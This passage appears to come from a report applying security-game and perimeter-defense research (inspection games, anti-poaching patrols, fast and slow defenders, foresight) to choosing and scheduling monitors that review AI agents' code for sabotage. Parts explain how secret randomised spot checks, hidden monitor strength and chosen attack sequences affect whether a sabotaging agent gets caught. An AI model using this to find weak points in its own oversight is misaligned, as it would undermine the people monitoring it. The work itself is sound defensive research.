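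Code review fits this model well. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a day, 200 to the payment system and 800 to the website, with harms of 10 and 5. At the earlier prices, a middling review of every change costs $20 a day and leaves an expected loss of 4. The company could instead give every payment change a strong review and every website change a weak one. That costs $16, and the expected loss is 1 on the payment system and 2.75 on the website. The remaining $4 would pay to upgrade 400 website reviews from weak to middling. If the company picks those 400 at random and in secret, the loss on the website falls to about 2.4.

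The mixed pool does well in this example because only 200 of the 1,000 changes go to the payment system. If 800 did, strong reviews for all of them would cost $32, more than the whole budget.

Risk levels also have a counterpart, since a company may trust some of its agents more than others and review their changes lightly. An attacker would prefer to be one of the trusted agents, but the threat screening game assumes that it cannot arrange this. The assumption fails if an agent can earn trust by behaving well for a while.

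### Unlike detectors in many places

McCann and Dahan, in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, study a game between an inspector whose detectors have different catch rates and a smuggler whose goods have different values. Each location has limited hiding space and can take one detector at a time. The inspector tries to maximize the total value of the goods found, which the smuggler tries to minimize.

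In their example, five locations have room for 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 items, and the smuggler hides 16 items worth 108 in total. The inspector has four detectors, with catch rates of 90, 80, 80 and 55 percent, so one location has none. In equilibrium, the smuggler puts the less valuable items in the three largest locations and the most valuable ones in the two smallest. It randomises the placement so that the total value averages 24.7 in each of the three largest locations, 22 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth. The inspector rotates its three best detectors among the three largest locations, keeps the 55 percent detector at the fourth and leaves the fifth without one.

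By their formula, this finds goods worth 73.8 on average. Five equal detectors with the same total strength would each catch 61 percent and find goods worth 65.9. Among the three large locations, only the sum of the catch rates matters, so three detectors at 83.3 percent would do as well as one at 90 and two at 80. As with the two channels, unequal strengths help only where the stakes differ.

McCann and Dahan also ask which detectors an agency should buy. They model drug inspections at ports in California and Florida with a budget of $1 million a year. A German shepherd team costs $400,000 and is 86.8 percent accurate, a terrier team costs $200,000 and is 67 percent accurate, and a police trainee team costs $150,000 and is 50 percent accurate. A team can inspect at most 3.8 percent of a port's containers each week, and each port can take only one team.

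Terriers offer much more accuracy per dollar than German shepherds. The limit of one team per port is what can make the expensive dogs worth buying. Suppose, as a rough calculation, that smugglers spread drugs in proportion to container traffic. The agency could buy five terrier teams, or two German shepherd teams and one terrier team. Weighting each team's accuracy by its port's share of the state's traffic gives:

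| | Five terrier teams | Two shepherd teams, one terrier team |
|---|---|---|
| California | 63% | 71% |
| Florida | 58% | 48% |

California's two largest ports handle 75.8 percent of its traffic, so guarding them well is worthwhile. In Florida the top two handle only 40.9 percent, so covering more ports is better.

In the full model too, when the agency knows little about what the cartel will ship, it buys a few accurate teams in California and more of the cheap ones in Florida. With better intelligence, it adds cheaper teams in California to reach smaller ports that may receive valuable shipments, and switches to fewer, more accurate teams in Florida. Compared with complete uncertainty about six possible cargoes, knowing the cargo raises the value of seized drugs by an average of $20.04 million a year in California and $7.38 million in Florida.

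The dollar amounts depend on rough inputs, such as the assumption that the cartel can use 30 percent of the containers from regions it controls. The effect of concentration on purchases is easier to trust, because it follows from the limit of one team per port. Software companies don't face that limit, so they can put several cheap reviews on their most sensitive code.

### Fixed posts and moving patrols

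Patrollers can also differ in how freely they move. Wu, Xu and colleagues, in *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching*, model a reserve with professional rangers and local villagers. Earlier work on mixed patrols mostly paired rangers with sensors, which can raise an alert but cannot stop a poacher. Villagers can remove snares themselves, but they have less experience than rangers and usually want to patrol the same area all season, whereas rangers change areas from week to week.

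A poacher in this model observes the patrol plan and attacks the area that is best for the poacher. Suppose three areas are equally valuable, two villagers each provide 40 percent coverage, and a ranger provides 80 percent. If the villagers guard the first two areas and the ranger always guards the third, the poacher can choose an area with 40 percent coverage. If the ranger instead spends two thirds of the time in the third area and a sixth in each of the others, at times the poacher can't predict, all three areas have 53 percent coverage. This holds even if the poacher knows exactly where the villagers are, so only the ranger's movements have to stay secret. Similarly, a company could run cheap monitors in the open and keep the strong monitor's spot checks unpredictable.

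Wu and colleagues applied the model to 21 areas of tiger habitat in north-east China. They did not know how effective rangers and villagers are, so they tried 45 combinations of values in which rangers were at least as effective as villagers. The best plan improved the agency's modelled payoff over its current plan by 25.9 to 152.6 percent, with an average of 83.1 percent. For some areas, the direction of the change in coverage was the same in all 45 combinations. One area needed less coverage than it had, and another needed more.

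The choice of whom to hire was more sensitive to assumptions about effectiveness. A ranger costs three times as much as a villager. When rangers were assumed to be 80 percent effective and villagers 20 percent, hiring rangers first was better. At 60 and 40 percent, all the extra money was best spent on villagers. Dividing effectiveness by cost gives the same answers, so the hiring advice depends mainly on this ratio, which nobody has measured.

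The model also adds together the coverage of patrollers in the same area, so two villagers who each provide 40 percent provide 80 percent together. If they searched independently, they would catch 64 percent. This overstates how effective groups of weak patrollers are, although the error matters little when the plan spreads them out.

### Choosing the team and its plan together

The value of a team depends on how the defender will use it, so a defender with money to spend has to consider which team to buy and how to use it together. Mc Carthy, Tambe and colleagues treat these as a single problem in *Preventing Illegal Logging*. In their model, loggers travel along roads and rivers from villages to valuable trees, and the defender buys patrols and places them on stretches of the network. Detection follows the "any alarm" rule, so loggers are detected if at least one patrol on their route detects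 them. Patrols' errors are independent, whether they share a stretch or are on different stretches of the route.

Their case study uses forests in Madagascar, with 11 villages, 10 forest targets worth between 100 and 300, and figures from local experts:

| | Cost per day | Catch rate, two stretches | Catch rate, three stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 8 | 90% | 80% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 70% | 60% |

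Volunteers have lower rates partly because they must call for backup, which gives loggers time to escape.

Whether police or volunteer patrols are the better buy depends on how many routes the loggers can take. A budget of 40 pays for five police patrols or eight volunteer patrols. If all loggers had to use one road, the five police patrols would miss about one group in 100,000, and the eight volunteer patrols about one in 15,000. If the loggers had many separate routes, the police could cover ten stretches with a 90 percent detection rate, and the volunteers could cover sixteen with a 70 percent rate. The volunteers would probably be more useful in that case.

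Finding the best plan for every affordable team would take too long, so Mc Carthy and colleagues first use a simplified map to make an optimistic estimate of how well each team could do. They then examine the most promising team in more detail, which lowers its estimate, and switch to another team whenever that one looks better. The search ends when a fully examined team beats the optimistic estimates for all the others. On the Madagascar map, the search took a little over three minutes with a budget of 10 and about an hour with a budget of 40. The larger budget cut the expected loss from 266 to 204.

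Experiments on artificial maps compared the best team with random teams that also used up the budget. At a budget of 25, the random teams' results were almost 300 percent worse. This is good evidence that the choice of team matters, but random teams are a weak baseline. A comparison with the best team of identical patrols would show whether mixing different patrols helps.

*Hierarchical Planning in Security Games* (McCarthy, 2018) extends the joint choice of team and plan to threat screening. The best randomised plan may switch among so many schedules that staff make mistakes carrying it out, so McCarthy lets the defender limit the number of schedules and looks for the best plan within that limit. Software can easily follow a complicated plan, so the limit matters mainly for pools that include people.

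### When the best plan is hard to compute

In *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) work out when planning becomes hard because resources differ in which targets they can cover. If each resource covers one target at a time, a computer can find the best plan quickly, even when the resources are all different.

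The method starts with a table of the probabilities of sending each resource (row) to each target (column). No row or column may add up to more than one. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the defender can achieve these probabilities by choosing at random among assignments that send each resource to at most one target and no two resources to the same target. The method also works for monitors with different catch rates, because the average catch rate on a target is a weighted sum of the entries in its column.

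Planning becomes much harder when each resource covers a pair of targets, as an air marshal does on an outward and a return flight. Suppose four changes need review. One reviewer can take changes 1 and 2 or changes 3 and 4, and the other can take 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Whichever pairs they take, they overlap on one change and leave another unread. If each reviewer chooses by coin toss, each change therefore has a 75 percent chance of being read, not the 100 percent you would get by adding the two reviewers' 50 percent chances.

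Korzhyk and colleagues prove that when resources differ and cover pairs, finding the best plan is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games. This means that no known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. If the resources are identical, the best plan for pairs can still be found in a reasonable time. Differences between monitors therefore make the best plan harder to compute, which a comparison of catch rates leaves out.

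When monitors have fixed posts, differences in effectiveness alone can make planning hard. Wu and colleagues can plan quickly when all villagers are equally effective, but they prove that the problem becomes NP-hard when villagers differ in effectiveness. With two equally valuable areas, the best plan would split the villagers into two groups with equal total effectiveness, and deciding whether such a split exists is a classic hard problem.

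Approximate plans are often good enough, even though Sinha and colleagues prove that threat screening is hard even to approximate in the worst case. They put the number of possible assignments in their version at about 10^33. Earlier methods could handle 110 flights an hour, while Atlanta's airport can have 220 departures. Their method handled up to 280 flights, with results less than 1.5 percent below the best achievable. A company with a dozen monitors, each reading one change at a time, is in the easy case and doesn't need these methods.

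### Secrecy or an announced plan

Every randomised plan so far has depended on the defender hiding the actual assignment. The defender can also hide what resources it has. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues ask when hiding resources is better than announcing them.

In one example, a police station covers three districts, A, B and C. A successful attack costs 12 in A or B and 2 in C. The station has one patrol on half of all days and two on the others. If it reveals each day's number, its best plan on one-patrol days is to cover A and B half the time each, for an expected loss of 6. On two-patrol days, it covers A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, for an expected loss of 1.5 wherever the attacker strikes. The average over all days is 3.75.

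Now suppose that the station always shows one patrol and puts the second, when there is one, in plain clothes. The attacker then can't tell one-patrol days from two-patrol days. Attacking A or B brings it 6 on a one-patrol day. Even if it gets nothing on two-patrol days because the police cover both districts completely, it averages 3, which is more than the 2 it could get in C. The police can therefore leave C empty and guard A and B fully when they have two patrols. Their average loss is then 3.

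Guo and colleagues prove that this kind of secrecy is never worse than an announced plan in zero-sum games. In other games, an announced plan can be better. Suppose the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in district C, so they want the attacker to go there. If they announce their coverage on a two-patrol day, all three districts become equally attractive to the attacker. If the attacker then chooses C, the police gain 0.5 on average, compared with zero under secrecy. In random games with 20 targets, secrecy did better on average only when the two sides' interests were close to directly opposed, above about 0.93 on a scale where 0 means unrelated payoffs and 1 means a zero-sum game.

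McCann and Dahan find that an inspector gains nothing by hiding its detectors' catch rates. This seems to conflict with the police example, but the two models treat harm differently. In McCann and Dahan's model, harm depends on the item, so a kilogram of fentanyl does the same damage whichever port it enters. The smuggler's best plan depends only on the hiding places and the goods, so learning the catch rates would not change it. In the police example, harm depends on the place, and an attacker who knows the number of patrols knows when to switch to C.

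Hiding the monitors' strengths can help the company in the two-channel example for the same reason. With harms of 10 for the payment system and 5 for the website, an attacker facing the 80/40 pool can guarantee an expected harm of 2.67 by attacking the payment system a third of the time and the website otherwise. If the company instead has two 60 percent monitors, that plan still yields 2.67, but an attacker who knew the monitors were uniform would always attack the payment system and get 4. The company therefore gains if the attacker believes its uniform pool is mixed.

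### Tests in the field

Most of the field evidence concerns whether randomised patrols work at all. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether ARMOR, the patrol software at Los Angeles airport, prevents them, so its evaluators used indirect evidence. Seizures of firearms and drugs rose after its introduction, according to *AI for Social Impact*, and the police kept using it for ten years. The US Coast Guard found that a similar system made its patrols less predictable. It also reported more illicit activity in port without using more boats. Neither result separates the effect of the software from other changes at the time.

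A trial on the Los Angeles rail system gives firmer evidence, because fare evasion is common enough to measure. The first schedules failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers. The researchers then built schedules that allowed for interruptions and compared them with the usual patrols over 21 days in 2013. Officers who followed the new schedules caught significantly more fare evaders.

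Ranger patrols in Uganda tested a different part of the approach, predicting where poachers will strike. Over eight months, rangers visited 27 areas that a model had rated as high or low risk. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked in the high-risk areas as in the low-risk ones. This supports sending more effort where attacks are likely, but the test did not vary the strength of the patrols.

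None of these trials compared a mixed team with a uniform one of the same cost. The model behind ARMOR treated police units as interchangeable. Researchers have tested threat screening on real airport data. The results for Madagascar, the tiger reserve and the ports come from calculations. Wu and colleagues plan to work with the local forest bureau on future patrols, and to hold a competition in which rangers and villagers search for poaching tools at known locations. The competition would measure the effectiveness figures their hiring advice depends on.

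## Foresight: defending a perimeter with fast and slow defenders

In a security game, the defender has to place its resources before it knows where the attack will come. Mobile guards who see an attack coming can instead go to meet it. Adler and colleagues' model of fast and slow robots is simple enough to show how this foresight changes the value of mixing the two types.

### Two defenders on a circle

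The perimeter is a circle of circumference 1, so no two points on it are more than 1/2 apart. Two defenders move along it with top speeds v₁ and v₂, where v₁ is the larger, and they share a fixed speed budget V = v₁ + v₂. They stop an attack if one of them is at the place where it lands when it lands. In one version of the model, one attack lands in each unit of time, so a defender with speed 0.3 can stop two attacks in a row only if they land at most 0.3 apart. In the other version, attacks land at random times, so two may arrive almost together.

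Defenders with full foresight know the place and time of every attack from the start, while those with one step of foresight learn where each attack will land one unit of time in advance. The attacks do not react to the defenders, and a defender in the right place always stops the attack. The defenders never have to search for an intruder, which may require a different kind of team.

In code review, the closest equivalent to a defender's speed is how quickly a monitor can switch between parts of the code. A monitor that has just reviewed the billing system needs time to understand the login code.

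### Planning with full foresight

Defenders who know every attack in advance need to plan which attacks each of them will stop. With 25 attacks and two defenders, there are about 847 billion ways to assign each attack to one defender or to neither, and most of them require a defender to be in two distant places at nearly the same time. Adler and colleagues find the best plan with dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining the solutions to smaller ones.

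Let f(a, b) be the smallest number of attacks that can get through if the fast defender stops attack a last and the slow one stops attack b last. A zero means that the defender stops nothing, so f(0, 0) is the total number of attacks. To work out f(6, 4), the computer looks at the defender with the later attack, here the fast one. Before attack 6, that defender either stopped nothing or stopped an earlier attack from which it could reach the sixth in time. If only attacks 1 and 3 are close enough, then

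f(6, 4) = min{ f(0, 4), f(1, 4), f(3, 4) } − 1.

The computer subtracts one because attack 6 no longer gets through. Choosing the defender with the later attack ensures that the other one has not already stopped attack 6, so the attack is not counted twice. The values on the right involve only earlier attacks, so the computer has already calculated them. The smallest value in the finished table is the best possible result, and tracing the choices backwards gives each defender's list.

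For n attacks and m defenders, this takes roughly (n + 1)^(m + 1) steps. With 25 attacks, that is about 18,000 steps for two defenders and about 309 million for five. The method also works when some attacks do more harm than others, by starting from the total harm and subtracting the harm of each attack the defenders stop.

### Why a mix does better on average

Adler and colleagues generated 200 random sequences of 25 attacks and found the best result for each pair of speeds on a fine grid, using the same sequences for every pair. For a given speed budget, a well-chosen unequal pair let fewer attacks through on average than two equally fast defenders, whether the attacks came at regular or random times. The slower defender's best share of the budget stayed nearly constant over a wide range of budgets. With regular attacks, the unequal pair kept its advantage almost up to a budget of 1/2,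 where an equal pair or a single defender with the whole budget stops every attack.

An invented case shows how foresight can help a mix. An equal pair has speeds of 0.2 and 0.2, and a mixed pair has speeds of 0.3 and 0.1. Two attacks land together at opposite points of the circle, and each pair can stop both by posting one defender at each point. One unit of time later, two more attacks land, each some way clockwise from one of the two points. In 60 percent of cases, one of these attacks is 0.05 from its point and the other is 0.28 from its own, and either point is equally likely to have the short trip. In the other 40 percent, both are 0.18 away. Out of the four attacks, the pairs stop:

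| Trips to the second two attacks | Chance | Equal pair | Mixed pair, slow defender has the shorter trip | Mixed pair, slow defender has the longer trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.28 | 60% | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.18 and 0.18 | 40% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

(When both trips are 0.18, the slow defender misses its attack wherever it stands.)

With full foresight, the mixed pair can always post the slow defender where the shorter trip will be, so it stops 3.6 attacks on average, compared with 3.4 for the equal pair. If the mixed pair sees only the first two attacks, it has to guess who should go where, and its average drops to 3.3. Foresight doesn't help the equal pair here, because it doesn't matter which of two identical defenders goes to which point.

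### Why one step of foresight reverses the result

Adler and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials of 25 regular attacks in which the defenders saw only the next attack. Giving the whole budget to one defender or splitting it equally now worked better than any other division.

When the defenders learn where the next attack will land, each can reach any point within an arc of length twice its speed, centred on its position. Two defenders together can reach at most 2v₁ + 2v₂ = 2V of the circle, and less if their arcs overlap. Since the next attack is equally likely to land anywhere, a team with a budget V below 1/2 can stop at most a fraction 2V of the attacks on average.

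A single defender with the whole budget achieves this maximum because it has only one arc. An equal pair also achieves it, because the two start at opposite points and, whenever one moves to stop an attack, the other moves the same distance in the same direction. They therefore stay opposite, and their arcs never overlap. With a budget of 0.4, either team stops 80 percent of attacks.

A mixed pair can't keep this up. Suppose the fast defender has speed 0.3 and stands at 0, the slow one has speed 0.1 and stands at 0.5, and the next attack will land at 0.3. Only the fast defender can stop it. Even if the slow one backs away to 0.6, the two end up 0.3 apart and their arcs overlap by 0.1. Their chance of stopping the following attack falls from 80 to 70 percent, and it can fall to 60 after an unlucky run.

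#### Should defenders always stop the attack in front of them?

The mixed pair might do better if the fast defender sometimes let an attack through to stay in a good position. Adler and colleagues conjecture that this never helps, but they prove it only when few attacks remain. Letting an attack through loses one interception for certain. It can improve the chance of stopping each later attack, but for the pair at 0.3 and 0.1 that improvement is at most 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. The gain therefore cannot exceed the loss when five or fewer attacks are still to come, but the trials had 25 attacks. The proof covers the fewest attacks for speeds of 3/8 and 1/8, where it holds only when at most four attacks remain after the current one.

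The main result holds despite the gap. The limit of 2V applies to every strategy, including one that lets attacks through on purpose, and a single defender or an equal pair reaches it. A better strategy could at most narrow the mixed pair's disadvantage. Adler and colleagues prove that defenders who always stop an attack when they can should also end each move as far apart as possible.

### A guarantee against every sequence

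The averages assume that attacks land at random. A defender may instead want to know what budget is enough to stop every possible sequence. For regular attacks, Adler and colleagues prove that two defenders can do so exactly when

v₁ ≥ 1/2 or v₁ + 3v₂ ≥ 1.

The first condition is enough because a defender with speed 1/2 can reach any point of the circle in one unit of time. For the second, we can assume that v₁ + 3v₂ = 1, since faster defenders can move more slowly. The defenders succeed if they are at least 2v₂ apart whenever they learn of the next attack.

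At that distance, their arcs cover the whole circle. The longer way round from one to the other is at most 1 − 2v₂, which equals v₁ + v₂, so their arcs meet on that side. The shorter way is at most 1/2, which is no more than v₁ + v₂ either. One of them can therefore reach the next attack, and they can keep their distance while doing it:

- If the slow defender can reach the attack, it goes, and the fast one copies its move. The distance between them does not change.
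- If it can't, the fast defender goes. The attack is then more than v₂ from the slow defender, which can back away until it is 2v₂ from the attack, or stay put if it is already that far.

They start at opposite points and repeat this for as long as attacks keep coming. (Adler and colleagues send the slow defender to the very end of its reach in the second case. When the attack is on the far side of the circle, that can bring it too close again, but stopping at 2v₂ repairs the proof.)

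#### Six attacks that beat a mixed pair

If neither condition holds, some sequence of at most six attacks gets past the defenders. Take speeds of 3/8 and 1/8, for which v₁ + 3v₂ is only 3/4. Number the points of the circle from −0.5 to 0.5, where both ends are the same point, and let the attacks land one unit of time apart at

0.27, −0.115, −0.25, 0.25, 0.115, −0.27.

(The formula in the paper repeats the attack at 0.25 by mistake.)

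The third and fourth attacks are at opposite points, so no single defender can stop both. Suppose the fast defender stops the third and the slow one stops the fourth, at 0.25. The fifth attack is 0.135 away from the slow defender, which can travel only 0.125 in time, so the fast one has to stop it. The sixth attack then gets through because neither defender can reach it. The fast defender is 0.385 away and can travel only 0.375. The slow defender was 0.48 away when it stopped the fourth attack, and it can have travelled only 0.25 in the two units of time since.

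Now suppose the slow defender stops the third attack, at −0.25, and the fast one stops the fourth. The sequence was built to defeat the defenders in this case too, as we can see by working backwards. The second attack landed 0.135 away from the third and one unit of time earlier, too far for the slow defender, so the fast one must have stopped it. But the first attack landed 0.385 from the second, too far for the fast defender, and 0.48 from the third, too far for the slow one, so it got through.

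The same construction works for any pair of speeds that meets neither condition. The fifth attack lands just outside the slow defender's reach from the fourth, and the sixth lands just outside the fast defender's reach from the fifth.

#### What a guarantee costs

If the slow defender has a share r of the budget, the two conditions become V ≥ 1/(2(1 − r)) and V ≥ 1/(1 + 2r). The smaller of these is the budget that guarantees a perfect defence:

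| Ratio of speeds | Slow defender's share | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| One defender | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 0.63 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 0.67 |
| 2 to 1 | 33% | 0.60 |
| Equal | 50% | 0.50 |

A mix always needs a larger budget than either uniform choice. A ratio of 3 to 1 needs the most, 2/3, which is a third more than an equal pair needs.

Longer foresight does not lower these budgets. The six attacks would get past the mixed pair even if it knew all of them from the start, while a pair that meets one of the conditions needs to see only the next attack. Foresight therefore gives a mix its advantage only on average, against attacks chosen without regard to the defenders. An attacker who knows the speeds can choose a sequence that beats a mixed pair whose budget is 1/2, even though an equal pair with the same budget would stop every attack. AI agents may or may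 not choose their attempts this carefully.

The theorem covers only whether any attack gets through, not how many do. A defender that can't stop every attack may still let far more through if it sees them late. One measure of this is the competitive ratio, which is the number of attacks the best plan with full foresight would stop, divided by the number a given strategy stops as the attacks appear. It is calculated for the sequence of attacks where this ratio is highest. *Competitive Perimeter Defense on a Line* (2021) shows that under some conditions a single defender can't guarantee a ratio below 2, so on some sequences it stops at most half as many attacks as it could with full foresight.

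Bajaj, Bopardikar and colleagues (2023), in *Competitive perimeter defense with a turret and a mobile vehicle*, apply the same analysis to two defenders with different abilities. The turret has a long range but can only turn on the spot, and the vehicle can go anywhere but catches only what is close to it. For some combinations of speeds and ranges, they give strategies that stop as many intruders on every sequence as full foresight would. For others, no strategy can guarantee any fixed fraction of that number. In the worst case, foresight may therefore add nothing or account for almost all the intruders stopped. The model always pairs one turret with one vehicle, so it doesn't show whether two turrets or two vehicles would need less foresight.

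### Defenders who foresee nothing

Adler and colleagues write that a mix is harmful when the defenders have "no information about the attacks". In their model, this phrase means one step of foresight, which still lets a well-placed team stop most attacks. Defenders who see nothing in advance have a different task, because they can only keep moving and hope to pass every point often enough.

Research on patrolling studies this case. Suppose an intruder needs one unit of time to cut through a fence, so a guard has to pass every point at least once in each unit of time. *Simple strategies versus optimal schedules in multi-agent patrolling* (2014) describes the obvious plan, in which each guard walks back and forth along a stretch of fence half as long as the distance it can cover in that time, returning to each end just in time. Under this plan, the total length protected depends only on the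 sum of the guards' speeds. Guards with speeds of 0.3 and 0.1 protect stretches of 0.15 and 0.05, for a total of 0.2, the same total as two guards with speeds of 0.2 who protect 0.1 each.

No schedule can protect more than twice as much fence as this one, but some do better than earlier researchers expected. In *On Fence Patrolling by Mobile Agents*, Dumitrescu, Ghosh and Tóth (2014) improve on an earlier schedule by Kawamura and Kobayashi for guards of different speeds, shortening the longest time any point of an open fence goes unvisited. They also disprove a conjecture about the best way to patrol a closed fence in one direction. *Optimal strategies for patrolling fences* (2018) remarks that guards of different speeds produce very surprising effects even in this simple setting.

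Unequal speeds do no harm under the obvious plan when the guards foresee nothing, hurt when they see one attack ahead, and help on average when they see every attack ahead, so the value of a mix doesn't simply rise with foresight. The comparison is rough, because a patrol is judged by its longest gap and the defenders on the circle by how many attacks they stop. Still, the one-step result doesn't show that a company whose monitors get no warning needs equal ones.

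### More defenders or faster ones

A budget can also go toward more defenders instead of faster ones. Adler and colleagues tested this with teams of equally fast defenders who have full foresight and must stop every attack. A computer can quickly find the smallest team that will do. It draws an arrow from each attack to every later attack that the same defender could reach in time. Each defender's work is then a path along the arrows, and the computer looks for the fewest paths that include every attack. The method requires identical defenders, since otherwise each would need a separate set of arrows.

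One defender is always necessary, so Adler and colleagues counted how many more the team needed. Across 1,000 random sequences for each setting, this number fell with speed v roughly as v^(−α), where α measures how well speed substitutes for extra defenders. α was always below 1, so doubling the speed cut the number of extra defenders by less than half. With five attacks α was about 0.8, and it fell to about 0.4 as the number of attacks grew, then levelled off.

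Suppose a team needs nine slow defenders, eight more than the minimum. At an α of 0.4, doubling everyone's speed reduces the eight to about six, so the team needs seven defenders and its total speed rises from 9 units to 14. Even at an α of 0.8, it would need between five and six defenders, with a total speed of about 11 units.

The advantage of having more defenders depends on the timing of the attacks. In these tests attacks came at random times, so two could land almost together in distant places, and a single defender can't stop both unless it is extremely fast. If attacks come one at a time at regular intervals and the defenders see only the next one, the number of defenders makes no difference. Any number of equally fast defenders can spread evenly around the circle and move in step, reaching the same fraction 2V as a single defender with the whole budget.

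Attackers who can change course make the trade-off harder to calculate. *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026) considers one attacker who starts next to the boundary and moves faster than the defenders, who are identical. It derives a formula for when the attacker wins, which could help compare adding defenders with making them faster or extending their reach.

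### Larger teams and limited foresight

Because the dynamic program slows down so quickly as defenders are added, Adler and colleagues tested mixes of only two. Feng and Yu (2023), in *Efficient Algorithms for Boundary Defense with Heterogeneous Defenders*, found a way to plan for dozens. Their method picks two defenders, takes the attacks that either already stops and those that nobody stops, and uses the dynamic program to divide them between the two. It then repeats this for every other pair. The method does not guarantee the best plan, but wherever they could compute the best plan, theirs stopped almost as many attacks.

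They used it to test teams of five defenders. For each team, they drew the speeds at random between a minimum of 1 and a chosen maximum, then rescaled them to add up to 15. Attacks came fast enough that even the best teams missed at least a fifth of them. Across 100 runs per setting, teams with equal speeds did worst. Teams stopped a larger share of attacks as the maximum rose to three or four times the minimum, but raising it further brought no improvement.

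The ratio of 3 or 4 appears to describe the range from which they drew the speeds, not the spread within each team. Five numbers drawn at random between 1 and 4 typically run from about 1.5 to 3.5, so the fastest defender in a typical team was only a little over twice as fast as the slowest. A company that copied the ratio would buy a more unequal team than the teams that did well in the test.

In another experiment, Feng and Yu limited how far ahead the defenders could see and had them replan whenever another attack came into view. Five defenders facing 400 attacks needed only a fairly short horizon to stop nearly all of them. In a typical run on a harder sequence of 140 attacks, the best plan with full foresight stopped 71, and a team that saw only part of the sequence at a time stopped 67.

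#### How much foresight does a mix need?

A mixed team must change from worse to better than a uniform one somewhere between one step of foresight and full foresight. Adler and colleagues leave finding that point to future work, and Feng and Yu's experiments don't locate it. Feng and Yu varied the mix in one test and foresight in another, keeping the range of speeds the same in the second. The teams in that second test soon stopped nearly every attack, so a better mix could have improved the results only slightly.

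Suppose the mixed pair in the invented case above has a forecast of which point will have the shorter trip, and the forecast is right with probability a. The pair then stops 3 + 0.6a of the four attacks on average, which equals the equal pair's 3.4 when a is two thirds. An imperfect forecast can therefore be enough to match the equal pair, but it has to be clearly better than a coin toss. The two-thirds figure depends on the invented distances and would be different for other attacks.

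More recent work models defenders who can fail. In *Adaptive Team Formation for Collaborative Perimeter Defense*, Santos and Macharet present methods, drawn from a 2025 thesis, for teams whose defenders have equal or unequal speeds. In their model, an intruder may slip past a defender who reaches it, and several defenders can try to catch the same intruder. The attempts are independent, so they combine like reviews under the "any alarm" rule.

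They tested six equally fast defenders in a simulation, with intruders that evaded each attempt between 10 and 90 percent of the time and differed greatly in value. The table shows the average share of the intruders' total value that the defenders captured:

| | At most one defender per intruder | Up to five defenders per intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of 1 metre per second | 44% | 63% |
| Speed of 5 metres per second | 48% | 80% |

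Letting slow defenders work together added nearly nineteen points, while making single defenders five times as fast added less than five. Working together accounted for 54 percent of the variation in results, and speed for 10 percent. Code reviewers can fail, as these defenders could, so this suggests that getting a monitor to the right change quickly may matter less than having several monitors read it. The test doesn't help locate the crossover, because its defenders all had the same speed.

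### Defenders that differ in kind

In all of these models, a fast defender can do everything that a slow one can. Hsu, Haile and Chaudhari (2022), in *A Model for Perimeter-Defense Problems with Heterogeneous Teams*, consider a team in which no defender is better overall than another. They base their model on the immune system, where each receptor recognises one kind of pathogen well and similar ones less well. This division of labour needs a different kind of foresight. The defenders have to know how common each type of attacker is, but not when or where the next attack will come.

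A type of attacker responsible for 80 percent of attacks should get less than 80 percent of the defenders, because harm grows for as long as an attacker goes unrecognised. Suppose each defender can handle only one type, and harm is proportional to the number of failed encounters before a defender succeeds. If a type makes up a fraction Q of attacks and a fraction P of the defenders handle it, the expected harm increases with the sum of Q/P over all types. This sum is lowest when P is proportional to the square root of Q.

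When two types make up 80 and 20 percent of attacks, the best team therefore divides its defenders two to one, giving the rarer type more than its proportional share. The sum is then 1.8, compared with 2 if the team divides its defenders equally or in proportion to the attacks. The rarer type would get an even larger share if its attacks also did more harm.

Defenders who can handle a broad range of attackers reduce the need for variety. Hsu and colleagues place defender and attacker types along a line and assume that the attackers' types follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. A defender's chance of success falls with the distance between its type and the attacker's, following a bell curve of width b. When harm is proportional to the number of failed encounters, the types in the best team follow a bell curve with variance 2s² − b². Specialists, for whom b is small, should be spread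 more widely than the attackers. As b grows, the best team becomes less varied, and once b reaches about 1.4 times s, every defender should be of the same type.

Speed has a similar effect when the line stands for places along a perimeter, because a fast defender can deal with intruders who arrive farther away. In one example, the best team is varied if the defenders move less than 14 times as fast as the attackers. Above that speed, all the defenders should start in the middle. Similarly, if a general monitor is good enough at spotting every kind of sabotage, a company has little reason to add a specialist for each.

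The defenders can also learn how common each type of attacker is. In Hsu and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 attackers and 1,000 defenders, the defenders started with no knowledge of the attackers and updated an estimate after every encounter. After about 100 rounds, the harm was never more than twice the harm with perfect knowledge. The estimate still contained errors, but it led to nearly the same team as perfect knowledge would have. The method could also follow a gradual change in the types of attacker, although less accurately when most attacks came from a few types.

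The updates use both the defenders' failures and their successes. But a company usually doesn't learn about the sabotage its monitors missed. If it estimated the threat from the attempts it caught, it would mostly see the kinds its monitors were already good at catching, and would buy more of the same monitors.

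## Weak monitors that alert strong ones

In most of the models so far, the monitor that finds an attack also stops it. A company can instead have a cheap monitor flag suspicious actions and an expensive one judge them. These monitors differ in role as well as in strength, and the cheap one needs a way to send its findings to the expensive one.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day, and the company can spend 2,000 units on reviewing them. A weak monitor costs 1 unit per review and flags half of the attacks and 5 percent of the harmless actions it reviews. A strong monitor costs 20 units per review and catches 90 percent of the attacks it reviews. Attacks are rare, and the monitors' errors are independent.

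A weak review of every action uses 1,000 units and produces about 50 flags, nearly all of them false alarms. The other 1,000 units cover a strong review of each flagged action. The company confirms an attack if the weak monitor flags it and the strong one then recognises it, which happens 0.5 × 0.9 = 45 percent of the time.

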